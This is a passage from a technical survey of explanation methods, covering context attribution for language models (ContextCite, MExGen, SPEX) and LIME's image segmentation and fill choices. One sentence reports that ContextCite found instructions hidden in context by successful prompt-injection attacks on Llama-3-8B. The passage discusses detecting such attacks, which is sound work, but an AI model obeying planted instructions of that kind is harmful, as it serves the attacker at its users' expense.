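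In one example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 samples are enough to fit the surrogate. Ordinary least squares would need at least 99. The Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero (a later section describes it), needs fewer because two sentences account for nearly all of the effect. If r of the d sentences matter, the number of samples required grows roughly as r log d, so going from 100 to 1,000 sentences raises it by only about half. Even so, 32 samples take about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the same samples can be reused for every statement in it.

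Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. They deleted the top one, three or five sentences and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. They also deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the surrogate ranked the effects correctly. With 32 samples, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity between each sentence and the response.

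Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the test with words as units on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. The surrogate ranked the effects of random deletions less accurately than it had with sentences. They suggest that a statement depends on more words than sentences, which weakens the case for a sparse surrogate, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

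Using words as units made the explanations more specific. When a model listed the field goals in a report of an American football game, the top-scoring word was "26", the distance in yards of one of them. In a sentence-level example from a news story, the top-scoring sentence reports an arrest and gives the man's name, his firm, the airport, the week and the two agencies involved. That sentence is easy to read and check, but its single score does not show which of those facts affected the summary.

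Sentences can also depend on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John.

### Facts that appear twice

If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one changes the model's output little, so leave-one-out can give both a score near zero. Deleting random sets of sentences works better because some samples lack both. But if a fact occurs in many sentences, or the model learned it in training, hardly any deletion has an effect.

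*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well deleting sources reveals where a claim in a generated answer came from. It uses AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models. ContextCite, with 64 samples per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.61. The paper suggests this is because the model can produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from memory, whichever source it used.

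This does not contradict the earlier results, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how deletions change the response, which is what the surrogate learns to predict. Their method, ContextCite, also does well when only one sentence could have caused the output. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B that hid an instruction in the context, it ranked that instruction first. Deletion scores should therefore be more useful for finding planted text than for checking whether an answer came from a particular document.

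*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tries to separate context from memory with leave-one-out scores. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and labels a unit as a source of the answer if its share is at least 1/d. A weakness of this rule is that if any score is positive, at least one unit counts as a source, however small its effect, because shares that add up to 1 cannot all be below 1/d.

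### MExGen: splitting only the sentences that matter

An explanation can use units of different sizes within the same text. MExGen, developed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and leaves the rest as sentences.

C-LIME, a variant of LIME, scores the units using ten model runs per unit. In most of the reported experiments, it removes at most three units at a time, which keeps the samples close to the original. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 6,000 runs, while scoring every sentence takes 300. If the user then splits three sentences into five phrases each, scoring the resulting 42 units takes another 420 runs, for a total of 720.

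MExGen finds phrases with a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. Starting from the root of the tree, usually the main verb, it makes each branch of up to ten tokens a phrase and divides longer branches further. It then merges some fragments, such as a preposition with its object. The resulting phrases may still separate a negation from the word it negates. In "The plot is not good", a standard parse attaches both "not" and "good" to "is", so the initial division separates them and only merging can rejoin them.

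Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much the output changed as they removed the top-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens. The table gives the area under the resulting curve (higher is better) for two sets of news summaries (XSUM and CNN/DM) and one set of questions (SQuAD). PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default method for text.

| Data and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
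|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beats both alternatives in every row. In three of the five rows, however, leave-one-out comes within 1.3 points of C-LIME with about a tenth of the runs, so it may be the better choice when each run costs money.

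They also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners whether they preferred explanations in sentences only or in a mixture of sentences and phrases. The practitioners chose the mixture 56.2% of the time and sentences only 43.8% of the time. This difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not clearly show that most readers want the finer detail.

### SPEX: combinations of units

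SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, keeps small units and looks for the combinations that matter. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five, far too many to test one by one. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over sets of units:

$$f(z) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap z|}\,F(T)$$

where |T ∩ z| is the number of units in the set T that are present in the sample. A set with a large F(T) is an important interaction. The method assumes that only a few of the 2^d values are large, and that these involve few units, usually fewer than five.

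SPEX arranges its samples so that the values F(T) fall into groups, and in many groups only one value is large. It then repeats the samples with certain switches flipped. Flipping a switch reverses the sign of F(T) if its unit belongs to T and leaves it unchanged otherwise. For the set of "not" and "good", flipping either word reverses the sign and flipping both restores it. The pattern of signs over a few dozen such flips identifies the members of T, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

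On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score units separately. In one case with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They altered the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and asked the model whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Scores for single words attributed the mistake to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction of those two occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

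This takes many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of units matters, most of the sets formed by removing one unit matter too. Boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one feature at a time, learn such patterns from few examples. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from them. It was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso on single units, which stopped improving as the number of samples grew.

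The size of the units still matters. Butler and colleagues use up to 8d log₂ d samples for d units, which is about 7,200 for 128 sentences and 37,000 for 512 words.

The explanation is also much longer. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to match the fidelity of the full set of trees, whereas a LIME user typically sees 5 or 10. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that working through interactions by hand is slow and that better displays are needed. Their comparison with human annotators shows that SPEX can find the right sentences, but not whether people can use the output, because nobody in it had to read a list of interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of text, not combinations.

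## Super-pixels as features: dividing an image into regions

Spaces and full stops already divide a text, but a photograph has no such divisions between the single pixel and the whole frame. An algorithm therefore has to divide it into regions before LIME can switch any of them off. LIME works with any division, and two divisions of the same photograph can lead to different explanations of the same prediction.

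### Why single pixels are poor units

Greying out one pixel of a photograph hardly ever changes a classifier's output. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image generally lies in the relationships between many pixels.

Removing a random half of the pixels doesn't make individual pixels workable as features, because every sample would look like the same picture under heavy static. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the surrogate would also need 50,177 coefficients, far more than 1,000 samples can determine.

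Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, note that a single pixel does not show where in the picture it came from or what it depicts. A super-pixel is large enough to have a texture and a recognisable place. They add that super-pixel algorithms tend to over-segment, or cut one object into several pieces, and they consider this mostly harmless because little information is lost. Over-segmentation does cause a problem for LIME, though, as the arithmetic further down shows.

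### Quickshift, LIME's default

Quickshift treats every pixel as a point in a space of five dimensions, three for its colour and two for its position. Two pixels are close in this space if they are near each other in the picture and also similar in colour. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It estimates the density at each pixel, which is high where many other pixels lie close by in the five dimensions.
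2. It links each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density.
3. It cuts every link that is longer than a set limit.
4. It follows the remaining links uphill. All pixels whose links lead to the same peak form one super-pixel.

In a photograph of a white plate on a dark table, a pixel in the middle of the plate is surrounded by white pixels, so its density is high. A pixel near the rim has fewer white neighbours, so its link points inwards. A dark pixel just beyond the rim is close to the plate's pixels in position but far from them in colour, so its link leads to a peak on the table.

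LIME uses scikit-image's version of quickshift, which has three parameters that matter here. Pydocs' *quickshift* page in the scikit-image documentation describes kernel_size as the width over which the algorithm smooths the density and max_dist as the limit on the length of links. Raising either gives fewer regions. The third parameter, ratio, sets the weight of colour against position. A higher ratio makes the same colour difference count as a longer distance, which usually splits a colourful picture into more regions.

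No parameter directly sets d, the number of super-pixels, so a user who wants 50 regions has to find the settings by trial and error. The same settings then give a different number on the next picture. LIME uses a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a ratio of 0.2, which produce around 100 super-pixels according to Garreau and Mardaoui. The library's defaults are 5, 10 and 1, and visualime, another implementation of LIME, uses 5, 6 and 0.7. A maximum distance of 6 or 10 cuts many links that LIME's 200 would keep, so "LIME with Quickshift" can divide the same image quite differently in different packages.

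### SLIC

SLIC, short for Simple Linear Iterative Clustering, lets the user ask for a number of regions, k. Schallner and colleagues describe its steps. For a picture of N pixels, the algorithm places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k). With 224 by 224 pixels and k = 49, the spacing is exactly 32 pixels. It moves each centre to the flattest spot among the neighbouring pixels, so that no region starts on an edge. Then it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, looking only at centres within a window of 2S by 2S, and measures nearness by

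$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the picture and m is a parameter for compactness. Each centre moves to the average colour and position of its pixels, and the assignment starts again. When the centres have almost stopped moving, the algorithm joins any stray pixels to a neighbouring region.

When a pixel is closer to one centre but more similar in colour to another, the parameter m determines which region it joins. Suppose a pixel is 24 pixels from centre A and differs from it in colour by 10, but is 8 pixels from centre B and differs from it in colour by 30. With S = 32 and m = 10, the combined distances are 12.5 to A and 30.1 to B, so the pixel joins A's region, which is more similar in colour. At m = 40 the two distances are equal, and above that the pixel joins B's region, whose centre is closer. A very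 high m therefore produces regions that are close to a grid of squares.

| Algorithm | Parameter | What it controls | Effect on d when raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel_size | Smoothing of the density | Falls |
| Quickshift | max_dist | Longest link allowed | Falls |
| Quickshift | ratio | Weight of colour | Usually rises |
| SLIC | k | Number of starting centres | Rises almost in step |
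| SLIC | m | Weight of position | Little change, but squarer regions |

SLIC's regions are fairly even in size, unlike those of some other algorithms. This matters because the weight LIME's default kernel gives a sample depends only on how many regions are missing, not on how large they are. If one of 72 regions is a blue sky that fills half the picture, a sample that lacks only that region still gets a weight of almost 1. visualime's guide *Image Segmentation* warns about this for an algorithm whose segments vary greatly in size, and recommends measuring the distance between the images themselves.

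### Electric guitar, acoustic guitar, Labrador

Ribeiro and colleagues made image explanations of this kind familiar with an example in which they gave Google's Inception network a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable classes were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. They set K = 10 and showed the super-pixels with positive coefficients for each class, greying out the rest of the picture.

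All three explanations divide the image into the same regions and differ only in the probability that the surrogate has to reproduce. Ribeiro and colleagues describe what the network uses to identify each class as "quite natural to humans". The explanation for "electric guitar" includes the fretboard, which they take as the reason for the mistake. They argue that such an explanation can increase trust in the classifier even when its top prediction is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable.

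However, the explanation shows which region mattered, but not what about that region mattered. Acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so a reader cannot learn from the highlighted patch what made this one look electric. The judgement that the explanations are natural is also based on looking at one picture. It would be easy to grey out the fretboard and see whether "electric guitar" then scores below "acoustic guitar", but the paper reports no such check.

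### Too coarse or too fine

Each region gets a single coefficient. If a small stamp decides the prediction but shares a region with a large piece of blank paper, the explanation highlights both, or neither if their effects cancel. Garreau and Mardaoui show that when the model is linear in the pixel values and hidden regions are filled with black, a region's coefficient is the sum of each pixel's weight times its value. If the stamp contributes 0.30 and the paper contributes −0.28, the region's coefficient is 0.02.

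Smaller regions can isolate the stamp, but they may also cut it up. Garreau and Mardaoui work out what happens with a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of some shape is lit and 0 otherwise. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of region j is

$$w_j \approx 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

Suppose the shape extends over p regions and the fill is black. Each region is present in half the samples, independently of the others, so the whole shape is visible in 1/2^p of them. Among the samples that contain region j, it is visible in 1/2^(p−1). The coefficient of region j is twice the difference between these shares, 2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1). If the shape lies inside a single region, that region's coefficient is 1. If it spans two regions, each gets 0.5. The coefficient falls to 0.125 for four regions and to less than 0.01 for eight, when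 only about four samples in 1,000 show the whole shape. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the pattern on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples. Real networks usually respond to part of a shape as well, so their coefficients should still shrink as p grows, but more slowly.

As the number of regions d grows, the coefficients shrink, but their random error stays about the same as long as the samples far outnumber the regions. The error increases sharply as d approaches the number of samples. Dividing an image more finely therefore makes the effects smaller relative to the noise, and the order of the regions begins to change from run to run. Like the convergence theorem for text, Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem for images requires unrealistically many samples, and the number required grows with the seventh power of d.

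### A test on scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, examined how much the division matters when the image is a page. They used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. They took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it further on the collection's 320,000 training pages. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and are often confused by the network.

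Their version of LIME paints missing regions black, draws all 0/1 vectors with equal probability and puts no limit on the number of features. They varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000. Their kernel gives little extra weight to the more complete images, so the surrogate, like ContextCite's, mostly describes the model's behaviour on inputs with about half their parts missing.

Besides Quickshift and SLIC, the experiments included regions designed for documents. A character-recognition program finds the blocks of text and draws a box around each. In one version, these boxes are the only regions. Other versions also divide the space between the boxes with a grid, ranging from a single cell to 30 by 10 cells. Another version uses a 4 by 4 grid without boxes.

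They measured rank consistency by running LIME repeatedly on the same page and comparing the order of the regions. The score is 1 if every run gives the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also reported the surrogate's R².

The other two measures, deletion and insertion, test whether the top-ranked regions influence the classifier. Deletion starts from the full page and blacks out regions in order of importance, recording the probability of the class after each step. With a good ranking, the probability falls early and the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion starts from a fully masked page and restores the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The last column below is insertion minus deletion, calculated from their figures.

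| Regions | Rank consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid, no boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Boxes, 1 × 1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Boxes, 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
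| Boxes, 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Boxes, 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Boxes, 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

These numbers come from the paper's results table, which the text contradicts in three places. The text swaps the deletion scores of Quickshift and SLIC. It also gives the plain grid a deletion score of 0.389 instead of 0.126. It attributes this high score to coarse cells bundling useful content with background, but a score of 0.126 needs much less explanation. Finally, the text says document-aware regions have substantially higher R² than super-pixels. In the table, all seven score higher than SLIC, but four score lower than Quickshift.

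With Quickshift's regions, LIME's ranking is hardly better than chance, despite the low deletion score. Removing and restoring regions in a random order gives equal areas on average, so a difference of zero, and the difference column lists 0.007 for Quickshift. Its deletion score is low because the probability collapses whichever regions go first.

Text boxes do best by a wide margin, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Adding a single region for everything outside the boxes reduces insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raises deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. This is probably because the white paper stays visible in the boxes-only version, so the network always gets something that looks like a page, while in the other versions the paper can also turn black. If so, some of the advantage comes from the paper rather than the boxes.

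Much of the gain in consistency probably comes from having fewer regions. The 4 by 4 grid has the highest consistency, although it cuts the page into 16 rectangles without regard to what is on it. As the grid between the boxes gets finer, consistency falls at every step, and it is below SLIC's from 10 by 10 cells on. Telnoff and colleagues also find that divisions with fewer regions need fewer samples to stabilize.

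R², by contrast, rises from 0.244 to 0.285 as the grid goes from 10 by 10 to 30 by 10. A regression with more coefficients can always fit its own samples more closely. With 300 coefficients and 1,000 samples, it would reach an R² of about 0.3 on pure noise. If Telnoff and colleagues computed R² on the samples used for the fit, this could explain the rise and why Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC even though its ranking is much less stable.

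### The identification code

RVL-CDIP is a good test case because of a known flaw. Many of its pages carry a printed identification code that differs systematically between categories, and earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when the codes are covered. An explanation of a prediction that relies on the code should rank the code among the most important features.

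Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a user who looked at only the five or ten highest regions would not have seen it.

They blame coarse super-pixels, which merge the code with the surrounding paper. But if a region can rank 71st, the picture has at least 71 regions, far more than the 16 in the 4 by 4 grid. Granularity therefore depends on more than d, because the same division can be too coarse for a code a few millimetres high and needlessly fine for a blank margin.

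The 15 pages are the ones where the text boxes had already found the code, so the count does not measure whether SLIC finds it on pages where the boxes miss it. Telnoff and colleagues also do not report covering the code on these pages to see whether the prediction changes. Given what others have found about the dataset, the box explanations are probably right, but 15 pages are too few to estimate reliably how often SLIC fails.

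### Segmentation against the choice of method

Pihlgren and Främling asked which step of the procedure matters most, keeping the number of regions fixed. They compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres, and combined each with several sampling rules and five ways of computing the scores. The five included LIME's regression, Kernel SHAP and RISE, which scores a region by the average output over the samples that contain it. They explained three image networks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, using one photograph per class. Testing more than 300 combinations took nearly a billion runs of the networks.

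Their measure, Symmetric Relevance Gain, is in effect insertion minus deletion, in per cent. They cover the picture with its mean colour in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and subtract the second run's average probability from the first's.

For LIME, replacing the grid by SLIC raised the score from 15.0 to 17.4. On the same SLIC regions, Kernel SHAP scored 17.5 and RISE 18.0. Following the contours of the picture thus gained 2.4 points, while changing the method gained 0.6 at most. (One of the five methods, CIU, scored lower, but they did not run it with the better sampling rules.)

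Pihlgren and Främling also smoothed the replacement, letting the fill fade out towards a region's border instead of stopping at a hard edge. A pixel's score is then an average of the scores of nearby regions, weighted by how strongly each region's fill covers that pixel. Smoothing further raised LIME's score on SLIC regions, to 18.2, and changed the final display from a list of separate patches to a heat map.

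The number of samples had a larger effect than any of this. Averaged over both kinds of regions, LIME scored 6.8 with 50 random samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with 4,000 or more. With 49 regions and a constant term, LIME has 50 unknowns, so 50 samples barely determine them. RISE, which only takes averages, scored 16.0 with the same 50 samples. The choice of method matters little once there are enough samples, but a regression with that many regions is a poor choice when there are only a few.

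Studies that compare explanation methods often run each method with its own default way of dividing the image, and these results cast doubt on such comparisons. Pihlgren and Främling note that a high score means an explanation agrees with the model, but the explanation may not be more useful to people.

### From tuned super-pixels to whole objects

Schallner and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that the default can be a poor choice. They trained a network to recognise malaria in pictures of blood cells, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, each with one visible sign of the parasite, they compared LIME's top region with the area that people had marked. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover together.

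Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 when tuned. Felzenszwalb's method, which joins neighbouring pixels while the differences inside a region stay small, scored 0.86. SLIC scored 0.96. Compact-Watershed, which treats edges in the picture as ridges in a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points, scored 0.98.

Schallner and colleagues had tuned every method except the default Quickshift to maximise this same overlap. The scores therefore show how well each algorithm can match a human outline when tuned to do so. They are weaker evidence of whether LIME found what the network used, because a faithful explanation would score badly if the network relied on the colour of the background. Schallner and colleagues expect the algorithms to rank differently on other kinds of images, such as those with large and uneven features.

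Newer segmentation models have learned from large image collections to outline whole objects. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) uses one of them, Segment Anything, to make the regions for LIME. Segment Anything returns overlapping outlines, such as a car and its doors. The paper's method, DSEG-LIME, drops outlines smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with parts below wholes. At depth one, it explains the prediction using only the wholes and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. At depth two, it splits the most important wholes into their parts and runs LIME again, much as MExGen splits only the sentences that matter.

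They tested this on 100 pictures with EfficientNetB4, an image classifier. The average picture had 21 regions, and they adjusted the other algorithms to give a similar number. Each explanation used 256 samples and displayed at most three regions. The table shows their results for ordinary LIME.

| | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes without the displayed regions (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
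| Prediction stays with only those regions (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Incremental deletion (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Size of the explanation | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average rating by users (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 3.01 | 1.99 | 3.25 | 2.59 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for object-shaped regions. Removing the three displayed regions changed the prediction almost twice as often as with SLIC. But a region that contains the entire animal is bound to have this effect on almost any animal classifier, and the explanations were also somewhat larger. On the second row DSEG has no clear lead, and on incremental deletion, which removes regions one after another, SLIC and Watershed do better. (With three modified versions of LIME, DSEG does best on that measure too.)

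At depth two, where the regions are parts of objects, the first figure falls from 72 to 45, not far above SLIC's 39, and the second falls to 63, below SLIC's 74. The lead also depends on the classifier, since for ConvNeXt, a more recent network, the first row is 67 against 64. Most of the advantage seems to come from removing the object in one piece.

The ratings come from 87 people who each judged 20 pictures, and they preferred DSEG's explanation in 1,042 of 1,740 cases. However, they were asked which picture best explains the predicted concept, for example "airplane". A clean cut-out of an airplane is a good answer whichever parts of the image influenced the classifier.

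### Does the model use objects?

It makes sense to use regions that match objects, because a reader can then say what is missing from a sample, and the evidence for one object is not spread over eight regions with tiny coefficients. There are also few enough regions for a few hundred samples to be sufficient.

The objection is that such regions presuppose what kind of thing the classifier responds to. It may respond to a texture or to something in the background, as the husky and wolf classifier did with snow. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, and one of their examples illustrates the risk. EfficientNetB4's top prediction for a picture of a cross between a horse and a zebra is "zebra", with a probability of 0.17. At depth one, DSEG highlights the whole animal, which suggests that the network recognised a body. At depth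 two, it highlights striped parts of the coat, a detail that someone who stopped at depth one would have missed.

Object outlines can also fail completely. In a picture of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything returned the whole image as a single region, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC still produced usable pieces. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that ordinary super-pixels fail too, with boundaries that go wrong when the image is noisy or one object partly hides another. It lets the user draw regions by hand, which the program can then divide further. This works well for testing a particular suspicion, but a region that nobody thought of drawing may never get its own score.

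The same limit applies to the text boxes on scanned documents. They exposed the identification code because the code is text. If the network had relied on a dark scanning edge in the margin, no box would have contained it, and an explanation using only the boxes would have divided the credit among blocks of text. The plain grid would have included the edge in its cells because it covers the whole image regardless of content.

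For this reason, it seems unwise to rely on a single division. Object outlines or text boxes are a sensible start, since they give stable scores with few samples. A second run with SLIC or a grid includes the areas they leave out. If the two runs disagree about which areas matter to the classifier, one can mask each candidate area in the original image and run the classifier again. This check takes one run per area and does not depend on the surrogate.

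## What it means to remove a word or a region

A program can delete a word from a sentence and give the classifier the shorter sentence, but it can't delete a region from a photograph in the same way because most image networks need a value for every pixel. When LIME marks a super-pixel as absent, it gives those pixels different values. The super-pixel's coefficient therefore measures the effect of the original region relative to its replacement, and a different replacement can give a different coefficient.

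Descriptions of LIME differ on what replaces a hidden region. Ribeiro and colleagues displayed their image explanations with the other regions greyed out, and Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe the perturbed samples as greyed out too. But according to Garreau and Mardaoui, the software by default paints each hidden region in that region's own mean colour, which barely changes a patch of blue sky. The user can instead choose one colour for all hidden regions.

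### The fill in a linear model

The effect is easiest to see in a model that multiplies each pixel value x_u by a weight λ_u and adds up the results. Putting the earlier formula for a perturbed sample, with b_u as the fill's value at pixel u, into this model and collecting terms gives

$$f(h_x(z)) = \sum_u \lambda_u b_u + \sum_j z_j \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - b_u)$$

where J_j is the set of pixels in region j. The right-hand side is already a linear function of the switches, so the surrogate can match it exactly, whatever the kernel. The coefficient of region j is

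$$w_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - b_u)$$

and the constant term w_0 is the model's output for a picture that consists entirely of fill. (By default LIME fits images with ridge regression, which slightly penalises large coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui neglect the penalty because it is small next to 1,000 samples.)

Take a region of four pixels, each with a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a weight of 0.1. The region contributes 4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the model's output. Its coefficient depends on the fill:

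| Fill | Value of the fill | Coefficient | Share of the 0.32 that goes into w_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| The region's mean | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| White | 1 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same model, picture and division into regions, yet the region counts for the class, against it or not at all, depending on the row. R² cannot help choose between the rows, because the surrogate reproduces the model perfectly in all of them.

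With the mean colour, a coefficient differs from zero only if the model's weights vary with the pixel values within the region. Suppose the four pixels have the values 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.6, which also average 0.8. If all the weights are 0.1, the coefficient is still 0. If the weights are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, it is 0.08, against 0.40 with a black fill. LIME's default thus measures the effect of the detail inside a region and moves the effect of its overall colour into the constant term, which the display leaves out. If a model recognises a beach by a large area of sandy yellow, the display omits the colour effect that the model relies on.

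Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit, using a black fill and a linear model whose weights grow towards one corner. Five runs of LIME matched the prediction, including a coefficient of zero for a region that was already black.

### Thresholds and gradients

For non-linear models, the fill also affects which regions share the credit. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for a very wide kernel, which the previous section applied to shape detectors, is equivalent to the average output with region j visible minus the average output with the fill in its place. If the fill triggers the model as strongly as the original region did, the difference is zero.

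Suppose such a detector counts a pixel as lit when its value is above 0.5, and the shape it detects is a bright line that crosses three regions. Two of the regions are light, with mean values of 0.9 and 0.8, and one is dark, with a mean of 0.3. If LIME fills removed regions with black, each of the three gets a coefficient of 0.25, as before. If it fills them with their mean colour instead, the light regions stay above the threshold, and removing them doesn't change the detector's output. The dark region then gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If all three regions were light, all three coefficients would be 0, even though the detector had found its shape.

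Real networks are neither linear nor simple threshold rules, so Garreau and Mardaoui tried approximating them by a linear model and applying the formula above. The obvious approximation uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. But the gradient at the original picture can be close to zero when the network is very confident, and it says little about what happens on the way to a filled picture. They therefore averaged the gradient over a series of pictures that fade gradually from the original into the fill:

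$$w_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - b_u) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\bigl(x + \alpha(b - x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Each term in this sum is a pixel's score under integrated gradients, an explanation method from 2017 that needs access to the network's gradients. LIME's coefficient for a region should therefore be close to the sum of its pixels' scores.

Garreau and Mardaoui used Jaccard similarity to compare the five regions with the highest positive scores under each method, on 1,000 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs, the similarity was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and between 0.71 and 0.81 for three deeper ones. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. At 0.35, the two lists typically share two or three of their five regions. Random lists would score about 0.05, so the methods agree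 more than chance would predict, but not enough for one to replace the other on a modern network.

The approximation needed 20 gradients, while LIME needs 1,000 runs of the model. It fails completely for a random forest, because the forest's output changes in jumps and has a gradient of zero everywhere else. Agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the fill was a good choice, because both used the same fill.

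### How little the mean colour can hide

The default, which paints a region in its own average colour, looks less jarring than black, but it may leave the object visible. Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered every region except one, the probability fell to 9% with black but only to 77% with the average colours.

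If a linear surrogate reproduced both results exactly, the coefficients of all the hidden regions would add up to 0.74 when the regions are filled with black, but only 0.06 when they are filled with the mean colours. A user of the default settings would have to identify the most important regions from differences of a percentage point or less.

Sokol and Flach explain why so much of a picture survives when its regions are painted in their mean colour. Super-pixel boundaries tend to follow the edges of objects, so neighbouring regions get slightly different colours and the outline of the dog remains. Regions in a blurred background are already nearly uniform, so painting them this way changes almost nothing. Smaller regions make both problems worse, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The mean of a one-pixel region is the pixel's own value, so "removing" it changes nothing. Following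 the advice to divide a picture more finely to locate the evidence therefore makes LIME's default fill less effective at removing information.

Filling all hidden regions with a single colour erases the edges between them, but not the edges between hidden and visible parts. It also assumes that the classifier is neutral towards that colour, but white may count as evidence for snow and black for night. In the paper's latest version, from 2024, Sokol and Flach again conclude that image explanations are sensitive to both the size of the regions and the fill colour. The figures for the dog are out of date, since they describe one photograph and a classifier from 2020 or earlier, but the reasons for the difference do not depend on the classifier's age.

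The fall to 9% may mean that black hid the dog, or that the network had never seen a photograph of one patch of fur on a black background and its output for such a picture has little to do with dogs. It is therefore too early to conclude that black is the better fill.

### Damage that looks like evidence

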